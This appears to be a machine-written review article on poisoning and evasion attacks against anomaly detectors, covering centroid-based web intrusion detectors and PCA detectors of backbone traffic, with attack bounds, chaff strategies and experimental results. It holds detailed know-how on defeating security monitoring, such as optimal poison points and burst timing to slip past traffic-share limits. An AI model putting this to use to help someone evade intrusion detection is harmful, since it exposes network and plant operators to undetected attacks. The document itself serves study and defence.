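# Poisoning and adversarial attacks on anomaly detectors

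## What anomaly detectors do and how they can be attacked

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that depart from what is normal in some setting, such as a card payment from a country the holder has never visited, a burst of odd requests to a web server, or a tank level that rises while the inlet valve is shut. Banks, network operators and factories do this continuously with anomaly detectors, which are models that learn from mostly normal data and then score each new input by how unusual it is. Security engineers value these detectors because they need no catalogue of known attacks and so can, in principle, flag one that nobody has seen before. An attacker can exploit this design by corrupting the data the detector learns from (poisoning) or by altering the input that a trained detector judges (evasion).

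### From a score to an alarm

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes normal behaviour as a probability distribution and defines an anomaly as a point where the density is at or below some small value. The true density is unknown in most applications, so a detector estimates it from training records or computes a substitute, such as a distance. It uses the result to give each input an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual inputs, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

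Suppose a detector gives ten normal records the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 8, and five anomalies the scores 5, 7, 9, 10 and 12. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | False alarms (of 10 normal records) | Missed anomalies (of 5) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 71% | 100% | 0.83 |
| 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 8.5 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |

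As the threshold rises, the false-positive rate (the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm) falls from 20% to zero, while the false-negative rate (the share of real anomalies the detector misses) increases from zero to 40%. No threshold brings both to zero, because the anomaly with score 5 ranks below two of the normal records. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of anomalies caught, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

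The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so scoring inputs at random would give an AUROC of about 50%. The fifteen records above make 50 pairs of one anomaly and one normal record. The anomaly scores higher in 47 of them, so the AUROC is 94%.

F1 depends on how common anomalies are, so F1 figures from data sets with different shares of anomalies are not directly comparable. If the threshold stays at 6.5 and the error rates stay the same, but there are 1,000 normal records for the same five anomalies, the detector raises 100 false alarms and 4 correct ones. Precision drops below 4% and F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.07, although the AUROC does not change.

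Operators can set the threshold from normal data alone by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate and using the score that produces it. Researchers often tune the threshold using labelled attacks instead, which a plant that has never recorded an attack could not do. For example, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, train their detectors on normal records but tune the thresholds for F1 on a separate validation set that contains labelled attacks.

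### The main families of detector

The simplest design measures distance to a centre. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study a detector that averages all its training points into a centre c and raises an alarm when the distance ‖x − c‖ from a new input x exceeds a radius r, so the normal region is a ball. A kernel function lets an algorithm compute distances as if it had first mapped the data into a space of many more dimensions, which can turn the ball into a much more complicated shape in the original space. Intrusion detection systems have used the method widely, partly because the average takes little computation to update when new data arrive.

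A one-class classifier learns a boundary around normal data without examples of anomalies. Support vector data description (SVDD) finds the smallest sphere, usually in a kernel feature space, that contains most of the training data. The one-class support vector machine instead finds a flat surface that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin. Both leave an adjustable share of the training points outside the boundary, and they are equivalent with the common Gaussian kernel.

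Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the training data vary most. A PCA detector projects a new input onto those directions and uses the distance between the input and its projection as the anomaly score. For example, the readings of two flow meters on one pipe rise and fall together, so pairs of readings lie close to a line. A pair with one reading high and the other low lies far from that line, so it gets a high score even if each reading is ordinary by itself.

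An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter code and rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the distance between the input and the rebuilt version, and the detector uses this error as its anomaly score. PCA is the special case in which both the compression and the rebuilding are linear. The method assumes that a network trained on normal data will rebuild normal inputs well and others badly. This often holds, but Ruff and colleagues point out that such models can also rebuild some anomalies well, and that the compression may create blind spots. An attacker trying to evade detection would look for these blind spots.

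Recurrent detectors look for values that occur in the wrong order, even when each value looks normal on its own. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and keeps a summary of what it has read. It can predict the next sensor value or log entry, and the score measures how far the real one differs from the prediction. Other recurrent detectors rebuild whole stretches of the sequence. Ozbek and colleagues use an autoencoder made of LSTM (long short-term memory) units, a common type of recurrent network, on windows of 30 consecutive readings, and they count a window as anomalous if any reading in it belongs to an attack. A missed anomaly is therefore a whole window for this detector but a single reading for most others, which makes them harder to compare.

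Much of the work on industrial detectors uses records from the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed in Singapore. The testbed is a scaled-down six-stage plant that produces about 5 gallons (19 litres) of filtered water a minute. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran the plant for 11 days, seven of them normal and four with attacks. They logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second, which gave 946,722 samples. They report 36 attacks, but iTrust, the centre that distributes the records, reports 41 over the same four days on its data page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*.

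### Ways to attack a detector

The word "attack" has two meanings in this literature. In the SWaT records, it means interference with the plant that the detector should catch, such as a false tank level that keeps a pump running. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls such interference an intrusion and reserves "attack" for actions against the learning system itself. Often, someone attacks the detector so that a later intrusion goes unnoticed.

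Their taxonomy has three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack alters the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training unchanged and probes the existing detector or analyses it offline. The second is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack produces false negatives by getting intrusions classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes useless and its operators may switch it off. The third runs from targeted attacks, which concern one or a few particular inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker accepts any successful input.

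*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later narrowed availability to denial of service, usually through false positives. This meaning is closest to how people now talk about a flood of false alarms.

Kloft and Laskov fit attacks on anomaly detectors into this scheme. The poisoning they study, in which an attacker adds training points until a given malicious input looks harmless, is a causative integrity attack. Mimicry, in which the attacker reshapes malicious data to resemble innocent data, is an exploratory integrity attack and a form of evasion. A "red herring" attack, in which the attacker sends junk to set off false alarms, is an exploratory availability attack. The remaining type, a causative availability attack, would be poisoning that makes an intrusion detector reject legitimate web connections.

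More recent guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses similar terms. It divides attacks on predictive models into training-stage attacks, which it calls poisoning, and deployment-stage attacks, which include evasion. It keeps integrity and availability as attacker goals and adds privacy, meaning the leakage of training data or details of the model.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. A white-box attacker knows the model in full, while a black-box attacker can only observe its outputs or build a substitute. Many attackers fall between the two. For example, Ozbek and colleagues assume a "gray-box" attacker who knows which features the detectors use and roughly how the pipeline works, but never interacts with the deployed model.

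Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows everything. They give two reasons. The first is Kerckhoffs's rule from cryptography, that security must not depend on keeping a mechanism secret. The second is practical, since anyone who can listen to the protected application's traffic can collect roughly the same benign data and train roughly the same model. The practical reason seems stronger for a web server than for a plant on a closed network, where an outsider may find it hard to record traffic. Even there, secrecy is fragile if the attacker can see how the system responds to inputs. As Barreno and colleagues observed, a reply as plain as "Request denied" lets an attacker map out which inputs the system accepts, and a few well-chosen probes may be enough for someone who knows the learning algorithm.

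Attacks also depend on what the attacker can access. An outsider who can send requests to a server can add to the training data but not edit what is already there, and Kloft and Laskov restrict their attacker to this. Someone who has broken into a plant's historian, the server that archives its readings, can also change old records. At detection time, an attacker may control only some of the sensors, and the false readings must still fit the physics of the process and the genuine readings from nearby sensors. The share of the training data that the attacker controls also matters. Barreno and colleagues concede in their 2010 paper that a learner can hardly learn anything useful if the attacker controls all of it, so the interesting cases are those in which the attacker controls only part.

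### Why detectors are more exposed than two-class classifiers

An ordinary spam filter is a two-class classifier that learns from messages labeled "spam" or "legitimate". If people label the messages carefully by hand, an attacker may write a training message but cannot choose its label. An anomaly detector usually learns from unlabeled data, and whatever enters the training pool counts as normal.

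Ruff and colleagues describe the training pool as a mixture in which a fraction η of the records are undetected anomalies. The more of this contamination there is, the more it distorts the boundary of the normal region. It can happen without an attacker, for example when engineers record a machine's "normal" operation while it is already wearing out. In industrial archives, Ozbek and colleagues point to missing labels, attack periods with the wrong start or end times, and careless merging of exported files. A poisoner deliberately adds records that go undetected in the same way.

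Retraining gives attackers further opportunities to poison a detector. Network traffic changes with the time of day and system calls change with the applications in use, so a detector trained only once would soon raise alarms at ordinary behaviour. Such change is usually called concept drift. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, defines it as a change in traffic statistics that leaves training and test data mismatched. The change may be in the inputs themselves, or in which inputs count as attacks, as when a new kind of attack appears. The distinction may not matter much in practice. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) treats any change large enough to degrade the model as a reason to retrain, although the size of a change does not show whether an attacker caused it.

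A detector also cannot easily sort out the data that arrive during a change. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes transitions in which a time series mixes the old normal pattern with the new one, which makes it hard to tell evolving behaviour from a real anomaly. In online learning, the extreme case, the detector updates itself during operation with newly observed data, possibly after every input. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that this gives an adversary the chance to shape the updates, and that a gradual attack may be difficult to notice. Retraining only on inputs that the current detector accepts still lets through any point just inside its boundary. Spam filters drift too, but they can be retrained with fresh labels.

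The third weakness lies in what training optimises. Ruff and colleagues write the risk of a classifier as a sum:

R(f) = E₊[ℓ(f(X), normal)] + E₋[ℓ(f(X), anomalous)]

Here f is the scoring function and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong classification. The first average runs over normal inputs and the second over anomalies. Unlike a two-class classifier, a detector without labelled anomalies has no training examples for the second term. With the first term alone, the best solution would be a ball large enough to hold every training point, which would fail to flag most anomalies. Designers therefore make training favour a small region. SVDD does this by penalising the size of the sphere, which one can justify by assuming that anomalies are equally likely anywhere in the space.

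That pressure restrains the boundary, but it doesn't depend on where the dangerous inputs lie. If an attacker plants points between the normal data and a particular intrusion, expanding the boundary to include them makes the region slightly larger and improves the fit to "normal" records, and the training objective measures only those two effects. In a two-class classifier, the loss would also increase as the boundary moved over known intrusions on that side.

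Defenders can restore some of this. According to Ruff and colleagues, even a few labelled anomalies can improve detection considerably. Barreno and colleagues suggested that, after training, defenders test the detector on a set of known intrusions and variants of them. If it misses unusually many, somebody may have tampered with the training data. Barreno and colleagues presented the idea as speculation and did not test how well it works, and such a set can only contain intrusions similar to ones already recorded.

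## Poisoning a detector that follows the average of recent web requests

The centroid detector, which measures how far an input lies from the average of its training data, is simple enough that a defender can calculate how much poisoned data it will withstand. The first such calculation came from work on virus and intrusion detection. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits it to a 2005 thesis by Blaine Nelson and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph. The 2006 paper analyzed a detector that keeps every input it accepts. Kloft and Laskov extended the analysis to detectors that discard old data and to attackers who control only part of the traffic, in a 2010 preprint and a revised 2012 journal version.

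### How the centre moves

The detector starts with a centre c₀, the average of n clean training points, and a radius r. If a new point x lies further than r from the current centre, the detector raises an alarm and learns nothing from the point. Otherwise it accepts the point and updates the centre. With unlimited memory, the centre after the i-th new point is the average of everything accepted so far:

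cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + (xᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(n + i)

The radius stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms. If the detector also learned its radius, attackers could poison that too.

A detector with unlimited memory becomes stiff. After a million requests, one more moves the centre by only a millionth of the distance between them, so the detector can no longer follow drift in normal traffic. Practical designs therefore keep a window of n points, and each accepted point replaces an old one:

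cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + (xᵢ − x_old)/n

The simplest rule for choosing x_old, "average-out", subtracts the current centre instead of a stored point, so the detector only has to store the centre.

### The attacker's best point

The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input A that now lies outside the ball. To do this, the attacker has to send points that the detector accepts and that drag the ball towards A. Sending A repeatedly does not move the ball, because the detector discards it every time.

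Let a be the direction from c₀ to A, as a vector of length one. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement, the distance the centre has moved in that direction, counted in radii:

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r

If A lies 1.18 radii from the original centre, the ball has to move 0.18 radii before its edge reaches A.

Any point the detector accepts has the form x = c + b, where c is the current centre and b is no longer than r. Under average-out, this point increases the displacement by (b·a)/(nr). The product b·a is largest when b points straight at A and has the full length r, so the best choice is

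x = c + r·a

which is the point on the edge of the ball nearest to A. Once the ball has moved, the next point can go slightly further out. Taking the largest possible step every time also gives the largest total displacement, both for average-out and for unlimited memory.

### Unlimited memory against a fixed window

With unlimited memory, the k-th poisoned point adds 1/(n + k) to the displacement, since it is one among n + k points in the average. The total after i points is

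Dᵢ = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

To reach a displacement D, the attacker therefore needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) points, which grows exponentially with D. This is Nelson and Joseph's result, and Barreno and colleagues gave the same bound in 2006.

Barreno and colleagues also considered a detector that retrains in rounds, where the attacker chooses how many points to send in each. Sending them all in the first round is inefficient because they land on the same edge and can move the centre by at most one radius. Points sent early also make the average harder to move later. More frequent retraining reduces the number of points the attack needs. By their bound, an attacker who supplies all of the data and wants to move the centre by 5 radii needs at least 3,125 points over 6 rounds, about 198 over 10 rounds, and about 55 if the number of rounds is unlimited.

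With a fixed window and the average-out rule, each poisoned point adds 1/n however many came before it, so

Dᵢ = i/n

and the attacker needs only nD points. The table compares the two cases for n = 1,000.

| Displacement needed (radii) | Poisoned points, unlimited memory | Poisoned points, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 |
| 2 | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

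Kloft and Laskov call the linear result "surprisingly pessimistic", and unlimited memory does make an enormous difference for distant targets, though it hardly matters for near ones. All the web exploits they later tested lay within 0.18 radii of the boundary, where an attacker needs only about 10% more points if the detector has unlimited memory. In that range, the protection comes mainly from a large n. A detector with unlimited memory acquires a large n by running for a long time, and a designer can get much the same effect by choosing a larger window, though the detector then adapts more slowly.

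### Which old point to discard

Average-out is one of four discarding rules that Kloft and Laskov consider. Another, random-out, removes a randomly chosen point from the window. On average that point lies at the current centre, so the expected displacement is again i/n.

"Oldest-out" removes the point that has been in the window longest. Kloft and Laskov treat it much like average-out, because in both cases the attacker knows in advance what will be removed. The update rule suggests that oldest-out is somewhat weaker. As long as the removed points are genuine, they lie on average at c₀, behind the centre's current position, so removing them pushes the centre further. Until the attacker has replaced the whole window, the expected displacement after i poison points is (1 + 1/n)ⁱ − 1 radii. For n = 1,000, a displacement of 0.18 radii takes 166 points, compared with 180 under average-out, and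 a full window of poison moves the centre 1.72 radii instead of 1.

The fourth rule, "nearest-out", removes the stored point closest to the new one to keep the window diverse. This appears to defend against poisoning, because a poisoned point at the edge of the ball would tend to replace another point near that edge and barely move the centre.

The attacker can work around this by choosing which stored point to push out. Each stored point has a Voronoi cell, the region of space closer to it than to any other stored point, and a new point anywhere in that cell replaces it. For each cell, the attacker uses standard optimisation software to find the position within both the cell and the ball that lies furthest from the stored point in the direction of A. The attacker then sends the best of these n positions. As the ball moves, a cell can end up entirely outside it. The cell's stored point then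 stays in the window permanently and holds the centre back, so the attacker has to replace such points before their cells leave the ball.

Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on windows of 100 points drawn from Gaussian distributions in 2 to 100 dimensions, with 500 poisoned points per run. The displacement grew linearly in every case, and the slope increased with the number of dimensions. Nearest-out was about as secure as unlimited memory in two dimensions, but less secure than average-out in high dimensions.

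A rough geometric argument explains the trend. Suppose the n cells are small balls of radius ρ that fill the large ball of radius r. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so rᵈ ≈ nρᵈ and ρ ≈ r/n^(1/d). Each poisoned point can shift one stored point by about ρ. With 100 stored points, ρ is a tenth of r in 2 dimensions, three quarters of r in 16 dimensions and 95% of r in 100. In high dimensions even the nearest stored point is almost a full radius away, so replacing it moves the centre nearly as far as replacing the average would. The effect levels off once there are more dimensions than stored points, because an optimal attack can stay within the space spanned by the stored points and the attack direction.

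### When normal traffic pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied every request the detector sees, but a real web server also has ordinary visitors. Kloft and Laskov analyse this case for average-out. In their model, each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise a normal point, drawn from a fixed distribution whose average is the original centre c₀.

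An attack point pushes the centre forward by 1/n radii. A normal point lies on average at c₀, which is D radii behind the current centre, so it pulls the centre back by D/n. Weighting the two by their frequencies gives

E(Dᵢ) = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)·E(Dᵢ₋₁) + ν/n

where i now counts all points and E stands for the expected value. Starting from zero, this has the solution

E(Dᵢ) = (1 − qⁱ)·ν/(1 − ν), with q = 1 − (1 − ν)/n

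Since q is below one, qⁱ shrinks towards zero, and the expected displacement approaches but never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), which is the number of attack requests per normal request. At this limit, the pull of the normal points balances the push of the poisoned ones. Under this model, poisoning gradually over weeks does not raise the limit, and a larger window only delays the approach to it.

Turned round, the formula gives the critical share of traffic that the attacker needs for a displacement D:

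ν = D/(1 + D)

An attacker needs about 15% of the traffic (0.18/1.18) for a displacement of 0.18 radii, 67% for 2 radii and 83% for 5 radii. The journal version states the condition for failure with the inequality reversed. The attack fails when the displacement it needs is greater than ν/(1 − ν). An older theorem by Kearns and Li, which Barreno and colleagues cite, has the same form. Under that theorem, a learner that must keep its error rate below ε can in general tolerate only a malicious share below ε/(1 + ε).

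Above the critical share, the attack works but takes longer. With n = 1,000 and a 16% share, the ceiling is 0.19 radii, and the expected displacement reaches 0.18 after about 3,450 requests. The attacker sends about 550 of these, three times the 180 that would be enough if there were no other traffic. With a 15% share, the ceiling is 0.176, so the expected displacement never reaches 0.18.

An individual run can still exceed the expected value. Kloft and Laskov prove that the variance approaches zero as the window and the number of points grow, and their simulation with a 5% share and a window of 100,000 closely followed the predicted curve. Results vary more with smaller windows. For n = 1,000 and a 15% share, their upper bound on the long-run standard deviation is 0.027 radii, several times the gap between 0.176 and 0.18. Because an intrusion only has to get through once, a defender with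 a window of this size should keep the attacker's share well below the critical value.

### Adding a limit on false alarms

The ceiling depends on the simplifying assumption that the detector accepts every normal point. In reality, as the ball moves towards A, normal points on the far side begin to fall outside it. The detector rejects them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the next push is more effective. If the detector rejected all normal points, it would learn only from the attacker's points, and the displacement would again grow as i/n.

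Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second condition. If the detector rejects more than a share α of normal points, the attack counts as discovered. In the preprint, Kloft and Laskov specify that the system then loads a safe earlier state and temporarily switches off learning. Under this rule

E(Dᵢ) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

which one can also write as (ν/(1 − ν) + α)/(1 − α). The limit α appears twice for two separate reasons. Up to a share α of the normal points no longer pull the centre back, which accounts for the division by 1 − α. The rejected points also lie mostly on the side away from A, so the accepted ones lean towards A, by at most α.

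A small α weakens the defense only slightly. With ν = 15% and α = 0.5%, the ceiling rises from 0.176 to 0.182 radii. The share that the theory guarantees to be harmless against a target 0.18 radii away drops from 15.3% to 14.8%.

The proof also assumes that normal data is symmetric about the centre along the attack direction, so that resetting the detector does not itself help the attacker. This assumption can fail with Gaussian kernels. Kloft and Laskov say the bounds are still sharp in practice, but their poisoning experiments use a linear kernel, so they do not test this claim.

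### Attacks on recorded web traffic

For these experiments, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web traffic at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They extracted 145,069 requests, averaging 489 bytes, and drew a random sample of 2,950 as normal data. To produce malicious requests, they launched 69 attack instances from 20 exploits in a virtual network, using Metasploit, a toolkit for testing a system's security by attacking it. They then adjusted the malicious requests to resemble the normal ones in details such as the server address, so that the detector could not use those details to tell them apart.

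The detector represents each request by the three-byte sequences it contains, as a vector with one dimension for each of the 256³ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. It scales every vector to the same length because variation in request size would otherwise spoil its accuracy. Without poisoning, its AUROC over false-positive rates below 1% was 0.987, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1.

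In practice, the best attack point is a list of coordinates, and there may be no real string of bytes that matches it. Finding the closest string is computationally intractable in general. But the best point is a combination of existing requests and the attack direction, so an attacker can approximate it by joining copies of requests in roughly the right proportions. The result must also reach the server without causing an error. One way is to put it in the body of a GET request, which the server ignores but the detector reads. The main drawback is that very large requests are conspicuous.

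In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all new traffic. Kloft and Laskov chose nearest-out because they considered the other rules trivial to attack. They used a window of 250 requests and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The traffic had enough effective dimensions to make nearest-out weak, since capturing 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests took 250 directions. The attack succeeded for all 20 exploits after overwriting 2% to 35% of the window, or about 5 to 88 requests. The ball moved at roughly half the average-out speed. Kloft and Laskov attributed the shortfall to the approximations needed to build real requests.

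They then calculated the critical share for each exploit, using 1,000 training requests. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, which gives critical shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the 20 fell between 13% and 15.2%, and the other five were below 10%. The share that matters to a defender is the lowest among the exploits that would work on their server.

Two simulations of average-out tested these predictions on the most distant and the nearest exploits. The most distant was an attack on the WebDAV component of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, with a predicted critical share of 15.2%. Poisoning succeeded when the attacker sent 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The nearest was an overflow in the ALT-N WebAdmin program, with a predicted share of 5.5%. Poisoning succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. This close agreement is good evidence that the formula describes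 the mechanism correctly, at least when normal requests come from an unchanging pool, as they did in both simulations.

### How far the defence can be trusted

Kloft and Laskov base a procedure on the analysis. The system caches new data (for example, over 24 hours) until it has enough to estimate the false-positive rate confidently. If the rate is acceptable, the detector learns from the cached data. If the rate is too high, the operator stops online learning and investigates.

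To choose a limit on the false positive rate, Kloft and Laskov mixed normal requests with poison aimed at the WebDAV exploit and measured false positives on 500 normal requests they had set aside. They chose α = 0.5% as high enough to avoid interrupting normal operation. With 500 requests, that limit falls between two and three false alarms, so a single unusual request could determine whether learning continues. They point out that a busy site could collect a much larger set. They don't report a run in which the limit stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, so the experiments support the traffic-share formula much more strongly than they support the limit.

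The need to generate a share of the traffic also protects busy sites better than quiet ones. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5% to 20% of the traffic on a highly visible site would probably be prohibitively expensive. Their recording, however, contains only about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker aiming at the most distant exploit would have to add 0.179 requests for every normal one, or around 2,600 a day, which is fewer than two a minute.

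The model treats the source of each request as an independent random draw, but a real attacker can do more damage by sending requests in a burst. At 14,500 requests a day, a normal one arrives about every six seconds. If an attacker sends 180 poisoned requests within one minute, only about ten normal ones arrive in that time, and with a window of 1,000 the ball moves almost 0.18 radii. Yet the attacker's share of the day's traffic is just over 1%. A cap on traffic share therefore has to hold over periods much shorter than the window takes to fill. Caching could help if the system fed the day's requests to the detector in random order, but Kloft and Laskov propose the cache only for estimating false positives.

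The analysis assumes that the distribution of normal traffic is stationary, but online learning is meant to adapt to changes in that distribution. Normal points pull the centre back to c₀ only if their own average stays there. If that average drifts by δ radii towards the exploit, as it might between day and night, the ceiling rises to ν/(1 − ν) + δ. A drift of 0.05 radii cuts the critical share for a target at 0.18 from 15.3% to 11.5%. An attacker who watches the traffic can wait until it drifts towards the exploit.

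Drift also complicates the false-positive alarm, because measuring false positives requires knowing which requests are normal. A trusted set of requests saved earlier can provide that, but it goes out of date. If legitimate traffic changes and the ball correctly follows it, the old requests start to fall outside the ball, and the system stops learning just when it needs to adapt. Counting alarms on live traffic avoids this problem but mixes false alarms with real intrusions. It also lets an attacker stop the detector from learning by sending junk requests that set off alarms.

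An alternative is to clean the data before the detector learns from them, which Cretu and colleagues proposed in 2008 under the name sanitisation. Their method trains many small models on separate parts of the data and discards whatever some of these models flag as anomalous. Kloft and Laskov accept that this can filter out small amounts of accidental contamination, but argue that an attacker who knows the small models could still craft points that all of them classify as normal to poison the next model.

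## Poisoning a principal-component detector of backbone traffic

A detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) learns the directions in which normal data vary as well as their center. An attacker can therefore turn those directions towards a planned intrusion, whereas poisoning a centroid detector can only move its center. Researchers at Berkeley and Intel demonstrated this attack on a PCA detector for internet backbone traffic. Their evidence is mainly experimental, and they give no equivalent of the displacement bounds for the centroid detector.

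### Finding a flood from link totals

An internet provider's backbone connects sites called points of presence, where customers' traffic enters and leaves. All the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another makes up a flow. The operator wants to know when a flow suddenly grows, for example because it carries a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim. Operators cannot easily measure each flow, but they can measure the total volume on each link. Because every link carries many flows, a flood in one can go unnoticed in the total.

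Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a way around this in 2004. They noticed that a few large flows dominate the traffic, so the volumes on dozens of links vary together in a small number of patterns. On Abilene, a research backbone in the United States, four principal components capture most of the variance in 54 link measurements. The method treats the subspace spanned by these components as the normal subspace.

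Every five minutes, the detector collects the link volumes into a vector y. Its anomaly score is the squared length of the residual, the part of y that the four components cannot account for:

s(y) = ‖(I − P)(y − c)‖²

Here c is the training average, P projects a vector onto the four components and I is the identity matrix. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold called the Q-statistic. It computes this threshold from the training data, assuming that residuals follow a normal distribution. Operators typically retrain the detector every week on the previous week's data.

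A flood of δ units along a flow adds δ to the traffic on every link of the flow's route. If r is a vector with a 1 for each of those links and a 0 for the rest, the flood changes the residual by δ(I − P)r. This change is zero when r lies in the normal subspace, so a flood of any size along such a flow leaves the score unchanged.

In his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) measured the length of (I − P)r for every Abilene flow. With clean training data, the median over 24 weeks was above 1 for 99% of flows, so each unit of flood traffic added at least one unit to the residual. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which lay so close to the normal subspace that an attacker could flood them without poisoning. For the other flows, the attacker first has to move the subspace closer to r.

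### How extra variance turns a component

Suppose a network has only two measurements, x and y, with their averages already subtracted. Normal traffic varies widely in x (variance 100) and little in y (variance 4), and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component is the x axis, so the residual is the value of y. If the threshold is three standard deviations of the residual, the detector raises an alarm when y is more than 6 from zero. A flood that adds 20 to y leaves a residual of 20 and sets off the alarm.

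Now suppose an attacker adds varying amounts of junk traffic to y during the training week and tends to send more when x is high. This raises the variance of y to 100 and gives x and y a covariance of 60. The first component is now the diagonal line x = y, with a variance of 160 along it and 40 across it. The same flood lies at 45 degrees to this line, so its residual falls to 20 × cos 45°, or about 14. The junk also spreads the training data around the new component, which raises the threshold to 3√40, or about 19, so the detector misses the flood.

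PCA is open to poisoning because it chooses its components by variance alone. Contamination scattered in no particular direction may hardly move them, but an attacker can put all of it along one flow. When the detector uses four components on a real network, the poisoned direction needs only enough variance to displace or tilt the weakest one. Each additional component captures less variance than the last, so it is easier for the attacker to displace. This may be why adding more components did not help the defender in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008).

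### Three attackers with different knowledge

Rubinstein and colleagues assume that the attacker controls customers' machines or a router at one site and wants to send a flood of traffic from there to another site. To prepare, the attacker sends junk traffic, called chaff, along the same flow while the detector is collecting training data. The attacker can add traffic but cannot delay or delete other people's. The attacker also does not falsify the routers' volume reports, because neighbouring sites' reports could expose the discrepancy.

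How well the attacker can place the chaff depends on what they know. An uninformed attacker decides at random in each five-minute slot whether to send a fixed amount θ or nothing. A locally informed attacker can see the current volume v on the link where the traffic enters, and sends

chaff = (max{0, v − α})^θ

where α is usually the link's average volume and θ now controls the strength of the attack. This scheme, "Add-More-If-Bigger", sends nothing in quiet periods and most at the peaks. It gets more variance from the same volume because variance depends on squared distance from the average. One extra unit in an average slot raises the squared distance from 0 to 1, but in a slot already 10 units above average it raises it from 100 to 121.

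A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can inject chaff anywhere. Nobody is likely to have these powers, and the researchers included them to explore how far variance injection could go. They wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem: find the chaff, within a fixed total volume, that allows the largest flood to go undetected. The exact problem was too hard to solve, so they simplified it to maximising

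‖(X + A)r‖

where X is the matrix of clean link measurements, with one row per time slot, and A is the chaff. The solutions put chaff only on the links of the target flow. One might have expected the attacker to do better by poisoning some huge flow that already dominates the components, but the analysis gives no support for this. It also suggests that an attacker confined to a single flow loses little by it, at least under the simplifying assumptions.

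### Results on the Abilene network

The experiments used traffic recorded on Abilene from March to September 2004. The network had 12 sites and therefore 144 flows, counting those that enter and leave at the same site. Its 54 "virtual links" consisted of 15 connections between sites, counted in both directions, plus one entry and one exit link per site. A week contains 2,016 five-minute measurements.

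In the main tests of *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues trained the detector on week 20 and tested it on week 21. They chose these weeks because PCA missed the fewest attacks in them. They poisoned one flow at a time and then simulated a flood on it in each time slot of the test week by replacing the flow's real volume with a fixed large value. Repeating this for all flows gave about 290,000 simulated attacks for each level of poisoning.

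With clean training data, PCA missed 3.67% of the floods. When Add-More-If-Bigger chaff raised the average traffic on the poisoned links by 10%, PCA missed 28%. Globally informed chaff of the same volume raised this to 38%, and at 30% extra traffic PCA missed more than 90%. Random chaff had the smallest effect.

The 2008 abstract gave lower figures for Add-More-If-Bigger. The false-negative rate doubled from 4% with 4% more traffic, and reached 24% with 10% more. The starting rates agree, since 3.67% rounds to 4%, so the chaff had less effect in the earlier experiments. The earlier formula also differs, in that it raises the difference from the average to the power θ without first replacing negative differences with zero. Most fractional powers of a negative number are not real, so the earlier experiments must have treated quiet periods in some way that the formula does not show. That may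 explain the gap of four percentage points, but so could a different choice of weeks, since the abstract does not identify the weeks it used.

Both figures are averages over flows, some of which were probably much easier to hide in than others, so they don't mean that a particular attacker has a one-in-four chance on every attempt. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try again after a failure, but every failed flood sets off an alarm, and another attempt on the same flow may well fail for the same reason.

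Poisoning also worsened performance at all other thresholds. With 20% extra traffic, the detector's average trade-off between detections and false alarms was close to that of random guessing, so an operator could not fix the detector by lowering the threshold.

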